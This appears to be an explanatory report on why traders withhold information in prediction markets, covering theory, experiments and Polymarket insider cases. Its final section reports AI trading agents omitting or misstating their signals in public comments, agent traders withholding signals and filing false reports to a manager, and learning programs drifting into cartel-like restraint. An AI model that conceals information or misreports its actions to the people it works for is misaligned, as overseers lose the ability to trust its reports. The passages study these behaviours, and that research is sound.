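In the example with two deliveries, Alice gains by staying silent, but she might gain more by bluffing. Suppose she knows that her component, and therefore the launch, will be late, but she raises the price from 0.25 to 0.50 as if she had good news. This costs her $0.405. If Bob has good news and believes her, he raises the price further, and she then earns more by correcting it to 0.

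Alice's profit depends on how much Bob trusts her move. If he is 75% sure that a rise to 0.50 means Alice has good news, and his news is also good, he sets the price to 0.75. If his news is bad, he sets it to 0 whatever Alice did. The table shows Alice's total expected profit, in dollars, from raising the price to 0.50 on her first move. If she waits instead, she expects to earn $0.347 whether her news is good or bad.

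| Bob's confidence that Alice has good news | Alice has good news | Alice has bad news (a bluff) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.399 | 0.053 |
| 75% | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| 90% | 0.197 | 0.746 |
| 100% | 0.144 | no limit |

If Bob is certain that the rise means good news, he sets the price to 1 when his own news is also good, and he faces an unlimited loss under the log score if Alice was bluffing. Alice would therefore bluff if Bob trusted her completely, so truthful betting can't be an equilibrium in this market. If he trusted her too little, she would gain by raising the price whenever her news was good, since he would leave much of the correction to her. When his confidence is between about 67% and 78%, she does best by waiting, whatever her news is. A similar range exists for every other first move, which is why waiting can be an equilibrium.

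Bluffing fails when the signals are the two test reports and the price starts at 0.50. Suppose Alice has a favourable report but moves the price to 0.20, and Bob believes her completely. The false move costs her $0.639 in expectation, and correcting the price after Bob's move earns back only $0.560. She loses $0.079 overall, whereas revealing her report would have earned her $0.193. This matches Chen and colleagues' result that truthful betting is an equilibrium under the log score when signals are conditionally independent.

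A bluff is profitable when the signals are not substitutes and the other traders believe the false move too readily. *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (Anunrojwong, Chen and colleagues, 2020) shows that Alice can't count on Bob being so easily fooled in equilibrium. In any equilibrium, her first move amounts to choosing a hint about her signal, possibly with some randomness, and setting the price that would be correct for someone who knew only that hint. Bob knows how she chooses her hints and allows for it. The paper also proves that the plan that would be best for Alice if she had to announce it in advance is very nearly an equilibrium when she doesn't have to.

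Some of her moves may still go against her belief. To reveal part of a yes-or-no signal, she might raise the price 90% of the time when the news is good and 10% of the time when it is bad. Raising it after bad news is a bluff, but Bob knows the percentages, so he isn't misled on average. In the model by Huddart and colleagues, an insider who must disclose trades uses random orders for a similar purpose.

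### Does the information come out in the end?

In the example with two deliveries, Alice's delay doesn't make the final price less accurate, because after her last move the price is 1 or 0 and always right.

Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, proves that this kind of eventual success is common in both Kyle's model and the market scoring rule. Trading takes place over a limited period, but traders get infinitely many turns before it ends, so none of them can wait for a last move. If a contract belongs to a large class that Ostrovsky calls separable, its price in every equilibrium approaches the value that someone with all the traders' information would give it.

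A contract is separable if traders can't all agree on a wrong value for it. More exactly, suppose traders share starting beliefs under which they would all give the contract the same value, whatever signals they received. If the contract is separable, that value must be the one their combined information implies.

The launch contract in the delivery example is separable. If everyone agrees on a price above 0, no trader can have bad news, because a trader with bad news would know that the contract was worthless and would disagree. The contract must therefore be worth 1. If everyone agrees on a price of 0, the contract must be worthless, because a trader with good news would disagree if there were any chance that the other trader also had good news.

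*Designing Informative Securities* (Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan, 2012) gives an example of a non-separable contract, which pays $1 if a candidate wins the US presidency. One trader, from Iowa, knows whether the candidate will win that state's early party vote. The other, an analyst in Washington, knows whether the general election will turn out the same way as the Iowa vote. Together they know whether the candidate will win the presidency, but if the four combinations of results are equally likely, each alone sees a 50% chance. The price stays at $0.50, and neither trader can learn anything from the other's honest trades.

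Such a contract fails for at least one set of starting beliefs, but not for all. If the candidate had a 60% chance of winning in Iowa, the analyst would value the contract at 0.60 or 0.40. The trader from Iowa could then learn everything the analyst knows from an honest trade by the analyst. Even with equal chances, a second contract on the Iowa vote would solve the problem, because the trader from Iowa could trade it and the analyst could then use its price to trade the contract on the presidency.

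In Ostrovsky's proof, equilibrium prices have no predictable trend and stay within fixed limits, so they must settle down. If the price of a separable contract settled at the wrong value, at least one trader would have information that contradicted it. That trader could profit by correcting the price, and over infinitely many turns it could profit without limit. It would have a better strategy than the one it was following, so the market could not have been in equilibrium.

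Ostrovsky's theorem sets no limit on how long the price takes to become accurate. Kong and Schoenebeck give a limit for traders who always state their true beliefs. After at most 200 rounds, no trader's remaining information would reduce uncertainty by more than a hundredth of the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Ostrovsky's traders may withhold information, and his theorem would still be true if they revealed most of it just before trading closed.

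The theorem also doesn't show how traders would find their equilibrium strategies, or that an equilibrium always exists. Chen and Waggoner note that no one has proved one exists for markets with infinitely many rounds in which later payments count as much as earlier ones. Even in a market with three moves, finding Alice's best first move can be difficult. Anunrojwong and colleagues found efficient methods for several special cases, for example when Alice's signal has only a few possible values and the scoring rule is smooth enough, but not for the general problem.

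Sponsors also face a hard calculation when they choose which contracts to sell. Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan show that selling a separate contract on every possible state of the world always lets traders express everything they know. But for a US presidential election, that would take more than 2⁵⁰ contracts, one for each combination of state results. Even if the sponsor cares about only one event, making the market work for every possible set of signals can require almost half as many contracts as there are states of the world. Choosing the smallest adequate set from a list of natural contracts is NP-hard, so no known method solves the problem quickly in every case.

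Finally, the theorem assumes that traders start with the same beliefs and know how everyone's signals relate to the outcome. That knowledge lets Bob infer Alice's news from her price. If they disagree about how reliable her source is, he may draw the wrong conclusion from an honest trade.

*Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (Galanis and Mikhalishchev, 2024) points out that a small change in traders' private information can make a separable contract non-separable. If traders can buy signals in every period, nearly all contracts aggregate information once the signals are cheap enough. *Information Aggregation Under Ambiguity* (Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis, 2019) shows that even a separable contract can fail to aggregate information when traders' beliefs are too vague to express as one probability and the traders dislike that vagueness. With such traders, a market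 maker that knows nothing about the outcome can influence how much information comes out by choosing the starting price.

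## Do people hold information back in experiments and real markets?

A trader who buys too little or too late may be withholding information on purpose, as Alice does when she waits for Bob. But the trader may instead dislike risk, misunderstand the market or lack money. The price looks the same in all these cases, so evidence of deliberate withholding has to rule out the other explanations.

### What laboratory prices leave out

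Experimenters can measure how much information a price leaves out if they supply the traders' information themselves. The standard design comes from *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets* (Plott and Sunder, 1988). Students traded certificates whose value depended on which of three states, X, Y or Z, had occurred. If the state was X, half the traders learned that it wasn't Y and the other half that it wasn't Z. No trader knew the state, but any two with different clues could have worked it out together.

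In one of these markets, a certificate was equally likely to be worth 50, 240 or 490 francs, the experiment's currency. Suppose its true value is 50. Traders who have ruled out 240 think it is worth 270 on average, and traders who have ruled out 490 think it is worth 145. If they rely only on their own clues, the price rises to 270. But anyone who had ruled out 50 would pay up to 365. If nobody offers more than 270, a careful trader can infer that nobody has ruled out 50, so 50 must be the true value.

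In an earlier version of their paper, Plott and Sunder (1983) noted that traders had "no obvious incentive" to reveal what they knew. Prices nevertheless came close to the true value in two of the three types of market they tested. Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2020), in *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*, repeated the experiments on those two types with 144 students and four times as much data, but replicated neither result. They then tested a fourth type, which resembles modern prediction markets. The table shows whether prices reflected the traders' combined information.

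| What people traded | Payoff for a given state | Original experiments | Later experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One certificate | Differed between traders | No | Not repeated |
| A certificate for each state | Differed between traders | Yes | No |
| One certificate | Same for everyone | Yes | No |
| A certificate for each state | Same for everyone | Not tested | Yes |

Withholding is an unlikely explanation for the failures. Six of the 12 traders had each clue, so anyone who held back would have left the profit to the other five. Lack of cash is also an unlikely explanation, because in the market with values of 50, 240 and 490, each trader started with 25,000 francs, enough to buy all 48 certificates at 490 each.

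Confusion fits the results better. Prices in the repeated experiments were, on average, further from the true value than from what traders would pay if they used their own clues fully but learned nothing from the price, though a measure based on the direction of price changes gave the opposite ranking. In the new type of market, traders improved with practice. When one certificate was going to pay 525 francs, its average price was 230 in the first period and 510 in the twelfth. *Learning from unrealized versus realized prices*, an experiment in which people traded a single risky asset, also suggests that prices may adjust slowly because traders find it hard to work out what a price implies about other people's information.

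Page and Siemroth (2021), in *How much information is incorporated in financial asset prices?*, estimated how much of traders' information was reflected in prices across many such experiments. According to Galanis, the data covered 664 markets from five studies. Prices reflected almost all public information but less than half of private information. Traders gain nothing by hiding public information and don't need to infer it from others' trades, so the gap could come from withholding, failure to learn from prices, or both.

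The estimate resembles the result in Kyle's single auction, where the price reflects half of the insider's information, but the similarity isn't evidence that people follow Kyle's strategy. His result applies to a lone insider who knows the asset's value, whereas in markets like Plott and Sunder's, several people share each clue and nobody knows the value.

Caution can also keep information out of prices. Mantovani and Filippin note in *When do prediction markets return average beliefs?* that a price equals traders' average belief only if the traders have particular attitudes to risk and don't learn from the price. In laboratory markets, Galanis and colleagues confirmed their theory that traders' dislike of vague probabilities can keep their information out of the price.

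### An experiment on deliberate delay

Experimenters can test for deliberate withholding by varying how much traders stand to gain by waiting. Jian and Sami (2012) did this in *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, using laboratory markets with a market scoring rule. Participants' signals were complements in some markets, where theory predicts delay, and substitutes in others.

When participants traded in a fixed order, those with complement signals delayed more, and information reached the price more slowly. This difference is better evidence of withholding than a low price alone, because general caution or lack of money should slow trading with both kinds of signal. The evidence isn't conclusive, since complement signals may be harder to interpret, and a confused participant might wait to see what others do.

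Jian and Sami found no sign that complement signals led to more bluffing, although theory predicted they would. Bluffing may be harder than delaying, which requires only patience, because a trader has to predict how others will respond.

When participants could trade whenever they liked, the predicted differences disappeared. A trader who doesn't know who will move next can't be sure of making the last correction, so waiting is riskier. Markets with a fixed trading order were also more accurate, even though those were the markets where traders delayed as predicted.

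Jian and Sami also compared a version of the market in which participants changed the probability directly with one in which they bought and sold contracts under an equivalent payment rule. The two versions performed about equally well. This suggests that asking for a probability instead of a trade doesn't by itself make people more open.

### Finding informed traders outside the laboratory

In a real market, researchers rarely know what each trader knows. In *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets*, Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues (2022) tried to infer it from trades on Almanis, a forecasting platform that used Hanson's market scoring rule with the log score. Between December 2015 and May 2017, the platform had 2,770 users and paid them about $105,000 in total, based on how much they increased their points balances.

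If a myopic trader in such a market raises the price to their belief of 0.70 and others push it back to 0.50, the trader should buy again. Bossaerts and colleagues analysed 152 markets and found that an average of 7.3% of traders, or about three people per market, repeatedly corrected the price in this way.

These traders' larger trades made the price a better guide to which events would happen, while larger trades by everyone else made it worse. According to Galanis, Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues (2024) also found in the published article that only the traders identified as informed earned the profits that theory predicts for informed traders. The same person could be informed about one subject and add noise on another. One participant, for example, repeatedly corrected prices in 64 markets but not in 42 others.

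Markets with two or more of these informed traders were also more accurate, and became accurate earlier, than markets with one or none, as Holden and Subrahmanyam's theory of competing insiders predicts. The pattern reversed in markets where scientists bet on whether published experiments would replicate. Prices in those markets were often so accurate that informed traders had few chances to correct them, so the method could not detect those traders.

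The scientists' markets also show that traders with small budgets can seem to withhold information. On Almanis, each user started with 1,000 points, and moving a price from 0.50 to 0.90 cost about 241. The scientists had much less money than Almanis users relative to the cost of moving prices, so they moved prices only part of the way to their beliefs. Bossaerts and colleagues compare the effect to extreme risk aversion.

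The method identifies people whose trades contain information, but it can't show whether they revealed all of it. It treats the price at which someone stops trading as their belief. A trader who believed an event was 80% likely but always stopped at 0.60 could still count as informed, with an apparent belief of 60%.

Roberto Gómez-Cram and colleagues also found that about 3% of traders on Polymarket accounted for most of the movement of prices towards the correct outcome, according to The Jerusalem Post's report on their working paper. These traders tended to react first to new information. The study covers 1.72 million accounts and about $13.76 billion in trades from 2023 to 2025.

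### Trading on inside knowledge

Criminal investigations can reveal what a trader knew before placing a bet, which trading records usually don't show. In April 2026 the US Justice Department announced charges against a soldier for allegedly using classified information to bet on Polymarket that the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, would be captured. According to the indictment, the soldier helped plan and carry out the operation.

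Prosecutors say the soldier created and funded an account around 26 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Soldier Charged With Using Classified Data to Bet on Maduro* (2026). The raid took place on 3 January. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the soldier allegedly bet a total of $32,000, won more than $400,000 and used pseudonymous accounts to conceal their identity. Mitts and Ofir (2026), in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, give higher figures for one of the accounts, which they say earned about $485,000 from $38,500. They also found that the account placed its largest trades hours before the public learned of the raid.

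If all those contracts paid out, their average price was between 7 and 8 cents. Someone who had helped plan the raid would probably have thought success much more likely than that, so the price reflected little of what this person knew. It's unclear from this why the price stayed low. The trader may have delayed the largest purchases to avoid raising it or to wait until they were sure the raid would go ahead, or may have had no more money to bet.

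Similar trades preceded the US-Israeli strike on Iran on 28 February 2026. Mitts and Ofir found six newly created Polymarket accounts that together earned about $1.2 million, buying some contracts for as little as $0.10. One account made its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance of a strike, and earned about $553,000. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the owners had inside information.

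Traders have a good reason to wait until the last minute, because others may copy them. Anyone can see Polymarket's trades on a public blockchain. In markets on major military events, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* found that one group of accounts consistently bet first, followed by large traders and automated programs. The early group earned the highest return on its money, but the followers made most of the profit.

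Using several accounts can hide the size of a position from these followers. It can also hide the trader's identity from an employer or the police, but that need not make the forecast worse, because a trader using a false name could still move the price all the way to their belief.

Mitts and Ofir also searched more than 93,000 Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026 for suspicious trading. They scored each account in each market on its profit, its timing, how consistently it bet on one side, and how large its bets were compared with other traders' bets and its own usual bets. The scoring flagged 210,718 pairs of account and market, with a win rate of 69.9% and an estimated $143 million in unusual profit.

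These numbers don't measure how many people traded on secrets. Because profit is one of the criteria, the method partly selects for winners. Mitts and Ofir acknowledge that some of the patterns may be coincidences and that some bets may have offset risks elsewhere. The search also ignores positions below $500 and can't detect people who deliberately bet small amounts to avoid attention, so it misses some of the traders who conceal their information best.

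Another method, the information leakage score introduced in *ForesightFlow* (2026), measures how much of a price change happened before the public news. A high score suggests that someone traded on the information early, while a low score could mean that insiders held back or that there were none.

### What platforms and authorities have done

Besides the Maduro case, Mitts and Ofir report that Israeli authorities have indicted a civilian and a military reservist for allegedly using classified wartime information to profit on Polymarket. An employee of the accounting firm KPMG reportedly faces charges over Polymarket bets on audit clients (Tupikova, 2026, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*). Polymarket has also referred dozens of its own traders to the US Justice Department (Tupikova, 2026, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice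 Department*).

In October 2026, Kalshi was examining a handful of much smaller bets that had correctly picked an unlikely candidate as the next White House press secretary, according to Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump's next press secretary* (2026).

US law doesn't generally require traders to reveal what they know. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains the main anti-fraud rule of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates prediction markets. Under this rule, traders may keep information private even if it would affect the price, unless silence would make something they have said misleading. Trading on confidential information is generally illegal only if the trader deceptively obtained or used it in breach of a duty to its source. Some platforms' rules are stricter than the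 law.

In *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders*, Haugh, Holden and Turk (2026) argue that people should remain free to trade on lawfully obtained information. They describe a 21-year-old who flew to San Francisco before the 2026 Super Bowl, timed rehearsals of the national anthem and reportedly made more than $50,000 by betting on its length. One purpose of a prediction market is to pay for such research.

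Restrictions on insider trading protect military and business secrets, but they can make the price less accurate. If everyone who knew about the Venezuelan raid had obeyed the law, the price wouldn't have reflected their information. So a price may be uninformative because insiders have a duty to keep what they know secret.

### Prediction markets against scored polls

Researchers have also compared the two kinds of reward on the same questions. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 participants in a geopolitical forecasting tournament either to trade in a market or to state probabilities in a poll, alone or in teams. The tournament covered 261 events and ranked traders by earnings and poll participants by Brier score.

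Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts, a result that Corgnet and colleagues cite as evidence for prediction markets. But the team polls were more accurate than the market when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, then adjusted the average to correct for systematic underconfidence or overconfidence.

The polls' advantage was greatest near the beginning of long-running questions, when strategic delay would most reduce the accuracy of a market price. But a lack of trading could have the same effect. The tournament market was a double auction, in which a trade needs both a willing buyer and a willing seller, so a trader who wanted to reveal a belief early might have found nobody to trade with.

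Later work supports the second explanation. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024), also by Atanasov and colleagues, found that markets with an automated market maker and the log score were more accurate than double auctions, especially on questions with little activity. An automated market maker is always ready to trade, but it doesn't remove the incentive to wait. The improvement therefore suggests that a shortage of trading partners explains at least part of the double auction's weakness.

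*Crowd Prediction Systems* also compared markets with team polls, using both large ordinary crowds and small groups of proven forecasters. The proven forecasters did better under either system. The two systems were about equally accurate and equally good at identifying the best forecasters.

The two systems can be equally accurate even if people were more honest under one of them. Suppose ten people believe an event is 80% likely but all report 70% out of caution. If they have underreported in this way before, a statistical adjustment can raise their average back to 80%, so the combined forecast is accurate even though every individual report was false. In a market, 99 informed people could stay silent, and the price would still be accurate if one other person traded on the same information.

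An inaccurate price doesn't prove concealment either. Galanis describes a field experiment in which Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi randomly shifted prices in 817 prediction markets. The effects were still visible 60 days later, so other traders had not fully corrected the prices. But those traders may not have noticed the change or known which price was right.

Researchers could test whether traders conceal their beliefs by privately asking them for probabilities while the market is open, paying them according to a proper scoring rule, and comparing their answers with their trades. The researchers would have to keep the answers secret until trading ended, because a trader who feared a leak would have the same reason to hide a belief from them as from the market.

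## What do AI agents do when their goal is trading profit?

Researchers can approximate this test better with AI agents than with people, because they can give an agent exactly one signal, read the private notes it writes while trading, and rerun the same market with a single change.

Some of these agents are prompted to seek profit, and others are trained with profit as the reward. If a prompted agent withholds its beliefs, it has either worked out from its instructions that doing so increases profit or followed a pattern from its earlier training. A trained agent may withhold its beliefs only because smaller orders earned more during training, even if it never considers what other traders would infer from its orders.

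### Three agents and three signals

In Galanis's markets, prompted agents traded on whether a company's profits would exceed 1 million. The answer depended on three independent signals about sales in three countries, each equally likely to be yes or no. Three agents traded in a fixed order for three, six or nine rounds. Each started with £1,000 and traded against an automated market maker that used the log score. On its turn, an agent saw past trades, its own earlier notes and how far purchases of various sizes would move the price. It then bought, sold or held, and wrote a private note. In half of the markets, it also posted a public comment.

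The main experiment, in January 2026, covered 3,500 markets and eight language models, from the small gemma3:4b to Gemini 3 Flash. In April, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. There were four levels of difficulty.

| Difficulty | The answer is yes if | Each agent knows | Actual signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two signals are yes | One signal | Yes, yes, yes |
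| Medium | All three are yes | One signal | Yes, yes, no |
| Hard | All three are yes | One signal | Yes, yes, yes |
| Very hard | Exactly two are yes | Two signals | Yes, yes, yes |

The agents' combined information always determined the answer, and all four contracts were separable, so Ostrovsky's theorem predicts an accurate price if trading continues long enough. Three rounds would be enough if each agent moved the price to its belief and the others drew the right conclusions. In the hard market, the price would go to 0.25, then 0.50, then 1.

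The very hard market requires more reasoning. The first agent sees two yeses and sets the price at 0.50, because the answer depends on the signal it can't see. The second agent does the same. The third agent sees two yeses as well, but it can infer its missing signal from the earlier trades. If that signal were no, the second agent would have seen one yes and one no. It would have known that its own missing signal was yes, because otherwise the first agent would have seen two noes and moved the price to 0. The second agent would therefore have raised the price to 1. Since it didn't, the third agent should conclude that all three signals are yes and set the price to 0.

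The table shows how often the final price was within 0.1 of the correct value, and how often it was confidently wrong, meaning more than 0.9 away. The January figures exclude markets in which agents read about earlier results.

| Difficulty | Correct, January | Correct, April | Confidently wrong, January | Confidently wrong, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 68.5% | 80.6% | 5.8% | 0% |
| Medium | 69.3% | 100% | 15.2% | 0% |
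| Hard | 44.0% | 51.4% | 26.4% | 18.8% |
| Very hard | 18.7% | 16.7% | 30.3% | 10.4% |

In the very hard markets, the April models were confidently wrong less often, but they were no better at finding the answer. Two thirds of their markets ended near 0.50, up from 37.6% in January. The price alone can't show whether the agents were holding back, because it also stays at 0.50 if no agent can work out what the earlier trades imply. The market is a version of a well-known logic puzzle, which the January models could describe fairly accurately when asked. Galanis found no sign in their messages that any of them recognised it while trading, though later models may do better.

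### An instruction to think ahead

Half of the agents had instructions to be myopic, and the other half had instructions to think about later rounds, including how each trade would affect other agents' beliefs. The choice of instructions made no significant difference to the accuracy of the final price, trading volume or profits, although the experiment could have missed small effects.

However, final accuracy is a weak test of whether agents withhold information. In all but the very hard markets, each agent held one independent signal. Under the log score, a far-sighted trader with such a signal should wait as long as possible before trading on it. Even if the instruction had made every agent do this, the final prices could have been just as accurate.

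In the easy and medium markets, the prices set by teams of the more capable January models closely followed those that truthful myopic traders would have set. The agents put their information into the price on their first turn, although in theory a far-sighted trader should wait. Trading late did seem valuable. In the first set of January markets, the agent that traded third earned about £77 more on average than the one that traded first.

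One agent's notes show how an agent can misstate its belief without concealing anything. The agent had been told to think ahead and was trading in an easy market. It knew that one signal was yes and correctly put the probability of a yes answer at 75%. With the price at 0.50, it should have bought about 110 shares, for an expected profit of about £13. It bought 534, which raised the price to about 0.995, and wrote in its private note that this price was still below its belief. At a 75% probability of yes, the purchase had an expected loss of about £65.

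On its next turn, the agent could have sold all its shares for about £534, because the price was 1.00. It kept them, even though it calculated that they were worth only £400.50 to it. The price happened to be right, because all three signals were yes, but anyone who saw the price after the first trade would have thought the agent was almost certain. A profit-seeking agent's trades reveal its belief only if it can work out which trade is profitable.

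### Guarded comments

In its public comment, the same agent wrote that the probability was well above the market price but didn't mention the signal behind this view. Private notes in these markets averaged 83.5 words and public comments 40, and the notes were longer on average in 99% of markets. Galanis doesn't treat this gap as proof of concealment, since a private note has to include the agent's reasoning and a few words are enough to reveal a signal.

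Galanis measured concealment by having Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each comment revealed the agent's signal, omitted it or stated the opposite. Compared with easy markets, the odds that a comment omitted or contradicted the signal were 3.3 times as high in medium markets, 2.5 times as high in hard ones and 3.9 times as high in very hard ones. The instruction to think ahead changed these odds by less than 1%.

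In about half of the January markets, agents first read a summary of earlier results, including the finding that public comments don't affect accuracy. The odds of leaving out or misstating the signal were 2.4 times as high with the summary as without it, and the gap between notes and comments was about 15 words larger. The markets with the summary all ran after the others, so something else could have changed in between. Still, the summary apparently affected the agents' candour, while an explicit instruction about long-term profit did not.

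The agents also hid little by being guarded in their comments. In an easy market, a first agent that trades truthfully moves the price to 0.75 if its signal is yes and to 0.25 if it is no, so anyone who can interpret that price can infer the signal even if the agent's comment leaves it out.

Galanis then looked at when the agents became more candid. An agent can't lose profit by revealing its signal once it has no more trades to make, so an agent that understood this might hide its signal early and reveal it on its last turn. The table gives the odds of concealment (omitting or misstating the signal) in nine-round markets, relative to round 1.

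| Round | Agent | Last turn? | Odds of concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Second | No | 0.68 |
| 3 | Third | No | 0.52 |
| 4 | First | No | 0.89 |
| 5 | Second | No | 0.85 |
| 6 | Third | No | 0.54 |
| 7 | First | Yes | 0.83 |
| 8 | Second | Yes | 0.94 |
| 9 | Third | Yes | 0.62 |

The agents were much more candid in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the final rounds of the three market lengths. Although every prompt stated how many rounds the market had, the third agent in a nine-round market was most candid in rounds 3 and 6, when it still had trades to make. The first and second agents were not significantly more candid on their last turns than in round 1. Galanis concludes that the agents were probably matching patterns, such as rounds whose numbers look final, rather than reasoning backwards from the end of the market.

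The evidence against planning is stronger than the evidence for this pattern. Rounds 3, 6 and 9 always belong to the third agent, so its position could explain its openness equally well. An agent that stays guarded on its last turn isn't making a mistake, since it neither gains nor loses by speaking. The third agent's openness in round 6 is harder to reconcile with a plan to maximise profit, because the other agents could use the signal before it traded again.

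### Pressure inside a trading firm

Agents may also hide information from a colleague. Zhang, Febbo and Saini (2026), in *Language–Action Decoupling*, simulated a firm in which prompted copies of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct played every role. A founder set the level of competitive pressure, and a manager reviewed two ranked traders. In each of ten rounds, each trader received a private signal that correctly predicted the market's direction 70% of the time. The trader decided whether to share the signal with the other trader, took a position and reported that position to the manager.

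In one setup, a fixed rule adjusted the traders' budgets based on what they had actually done, so a false report gained them nothing. In the other, the manager divided a pot of capital based on the traders' reports. Each setup produced 1,200 trader decisions. A trader was withholding if it kept back a signal that would have raised the firm's value.

| Result | Budgets set by a fixed rule | Budgets set by the manager |
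|---|---|---|
| Withholding without pressure | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| Withholding under pressure | 6.1% | 4.1% |
| False reports | 23 of 1,200 | 4 of 1,200 |

Under the fixed rule, withholding rose when the founder applied any pressure, but more pressure had no clear further effect. When the manager set budgets, the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. False reports were rarer in the setup where they might have brought a trader more capital, so the prospect of gain doesn't explain them. Only three of the four came before a budget decision, too few to show whether lying brought traders more capital.

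These traders competed for rank and capital within the firm, and sharing a signal didn't raise the prices they paid. The experiment therefore shows that competition can make a model less willing to share, but it doesn't test the effect of price impact.

It also gives a reason to compare what agents write with what they do. When the founder attached consequences to performance, the manager divided capital less equally. The average gap between the two traders' capital rose from 0.55 to 0.85, out of a total of 2.0, although much of the increase came from a single level of pressure. Yet only 0.3% of the manager's messages contained a phrase from the researchers' list of threats to take capital away. The list missed some threats that were worded differently, but searching the messages for such phrases would have revealed little about the manager's decisions. The traders' private notes were more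 useful, because they helped a statistical model identify withholding that cost the firm money in the same round, but not in the next one.

### Learning to trade less

In 2025 the finance researchers Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji trained simple learning programs to maximize trading profit in a version of Kyle's market with several informed traders. The programs learned to trade less aggressively than competing traders would in equilibrium, and earned more as a result. They had no instructions to cooperate and no way to communicate.

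The programs used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table with an estimate of how much each action will earn in each situation. After acting, the program updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + γ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α sets how quickly the estimate changes, and γ is the weight on future profit, so a program with γ = 0 is myopic. Early in training the program often picks actions at random, but later it nearly always picks the action with the highest estimate.

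Dou, Goldstein and Ji describe two mechanisms that could make such programs limit their trading. One is the threat of retaliation. Each trader keeps its orders small as long as the price is consistent with the others doing the same. If the price moves too much, the trader retaliates by trading heavily for a while, which lowers everyone's profit. The threat works only when there is little noise trading, because otherwise the traders can't tell whether a rival or a noise trader moved the price.

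The other mechanism is a learning error called over-pruning. In Kyle's market, noise orders move the price at which the informed trader buys, and a larger order magnifies the resulting gain or loss. Suppose a small order reliably earns about $10, while a large one earns either $42 or −$18 with equal chances, for an average of $12. A myopic program with α = 0.1 has correctly estimated both averages, so it places the large order. If it loses $18, its estimate for the large order falls to 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 18 = $9. The small order now has the higher estimate, so the program stops placing the large one and never corrects the $9 estimate.

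If the large order had earned $42, its estimate would have risen to $15. The program would have kept placing it, and further results would have pulled the estimate back towards $12. The program therefore corrects its overestimates of large orders, but its underestimates can persist.

Whether the traders are deterring each other or have learned badly, less information reaches people who rely on the price. If two informed traders in Kyle's model maximised their joint profit against the same pricing rule instead of competing, each would order 25% less, and the price would leave 47% of the variance in the asset's value unexplained, up from a third. A better learning method can cure over-pruning but might make a trader more skilled at using threats, so anyone trying to fix the problem needs to know which mechanism is causing it.

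### What happens when one trader breaks ranks

Researchers can distinguish the two mechanisms by how a rival reacts, but not by profits or order sizes. If a threat keeps orders small, a trader that suddenly orders more should lose money overall because its rivals respond by trading more heavily. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested this by copying a running market, forcing one trader in the copy to change its order for a single period, and letting both versions continue. Both versions used the same random draws, so any systematic difference in the rival's behaviour came from the forced order.

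When two Q-learners traded in Kyle's market, their trading was 86% of the way from the competitive level to the level that maximises joint profit. When one trader ordered more, its profit rose by 23% of what it would earn in a competitive period and its rival didn't react at all, so no threat of retaliation was keeping their orders small.

The results for myopic learners, which give no weight to future profit, confirmed that the threat of retaliation did not cause the restraint. If it had, these learners should have traded at the competitive level. They traded even less than the other learners, and less than traders maximising their joint profit would. Tran and Yu attribute this to over-pruning, in which one unlucky result leads a program to rule out large orders. The restraint disappeared when they also updated the estimates for orders that the program had not placed.

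When there was little noise trading, the rival did react somewhat, as the theory of threats would suggest. But ordering more was still profitable, so the reaction was too weak to deter it.

The test can detect retaliation. Q-learners that set prices for competing products responded to a rival's price cut with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the rival lost money by cutting. Language models told to punish a rival's aggressive trading also reacted measurably. So a flaw in the test is unlikely to explain why the Q-learners in Kyle's market didn't react.

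### A habit that looks like a cartel

Tran and Yu also trained small language models on trading profit, using a method similar to the one Turtel and colleagues used for forecasts. The software compared eight trading sessions that used the same random draws, and every trader was a copy of the model in training.

Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 600 million parameters, learned to order the number of shares that its prompt gave as the asset's value. If the asset was worth 1 more than average, the model ordered 1 share. In a market where the noise orders had a standard deviation of 2, two such traders earned about 1.15 times the competitive profit, which is roughly what a cartel would earn. But whenever one trader was forced to deviate, the other did not change its orders. The model also ordered the same amount when it was the only informed trader, and when training rewarded it only for the current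 period.

The table compares this habit with the orders that theory prescribes for two traders when the asset is worth 1 more than average. Only the last row matches a market described above. The other rows show how the same habit would look with less noise.

| Standard deviation of noise orders | Competitive order | Cartel order | Learned order | Variance the price leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
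| 1 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 1 | 20% |
| 1.41 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.06 | 1 | 50% |

Competing traders would leave 33% unexplained in all three markets. A trader with the fixed habit would look reckless in the first market, competitive in the second and secretive in the third, so a company that tested it in only one could reach any of these conclusions, depending on the market.

Training didn't always produce this habit. The larger Qwen3-1.7B ended close to the competitive level in both low-noise and high-noise markets.

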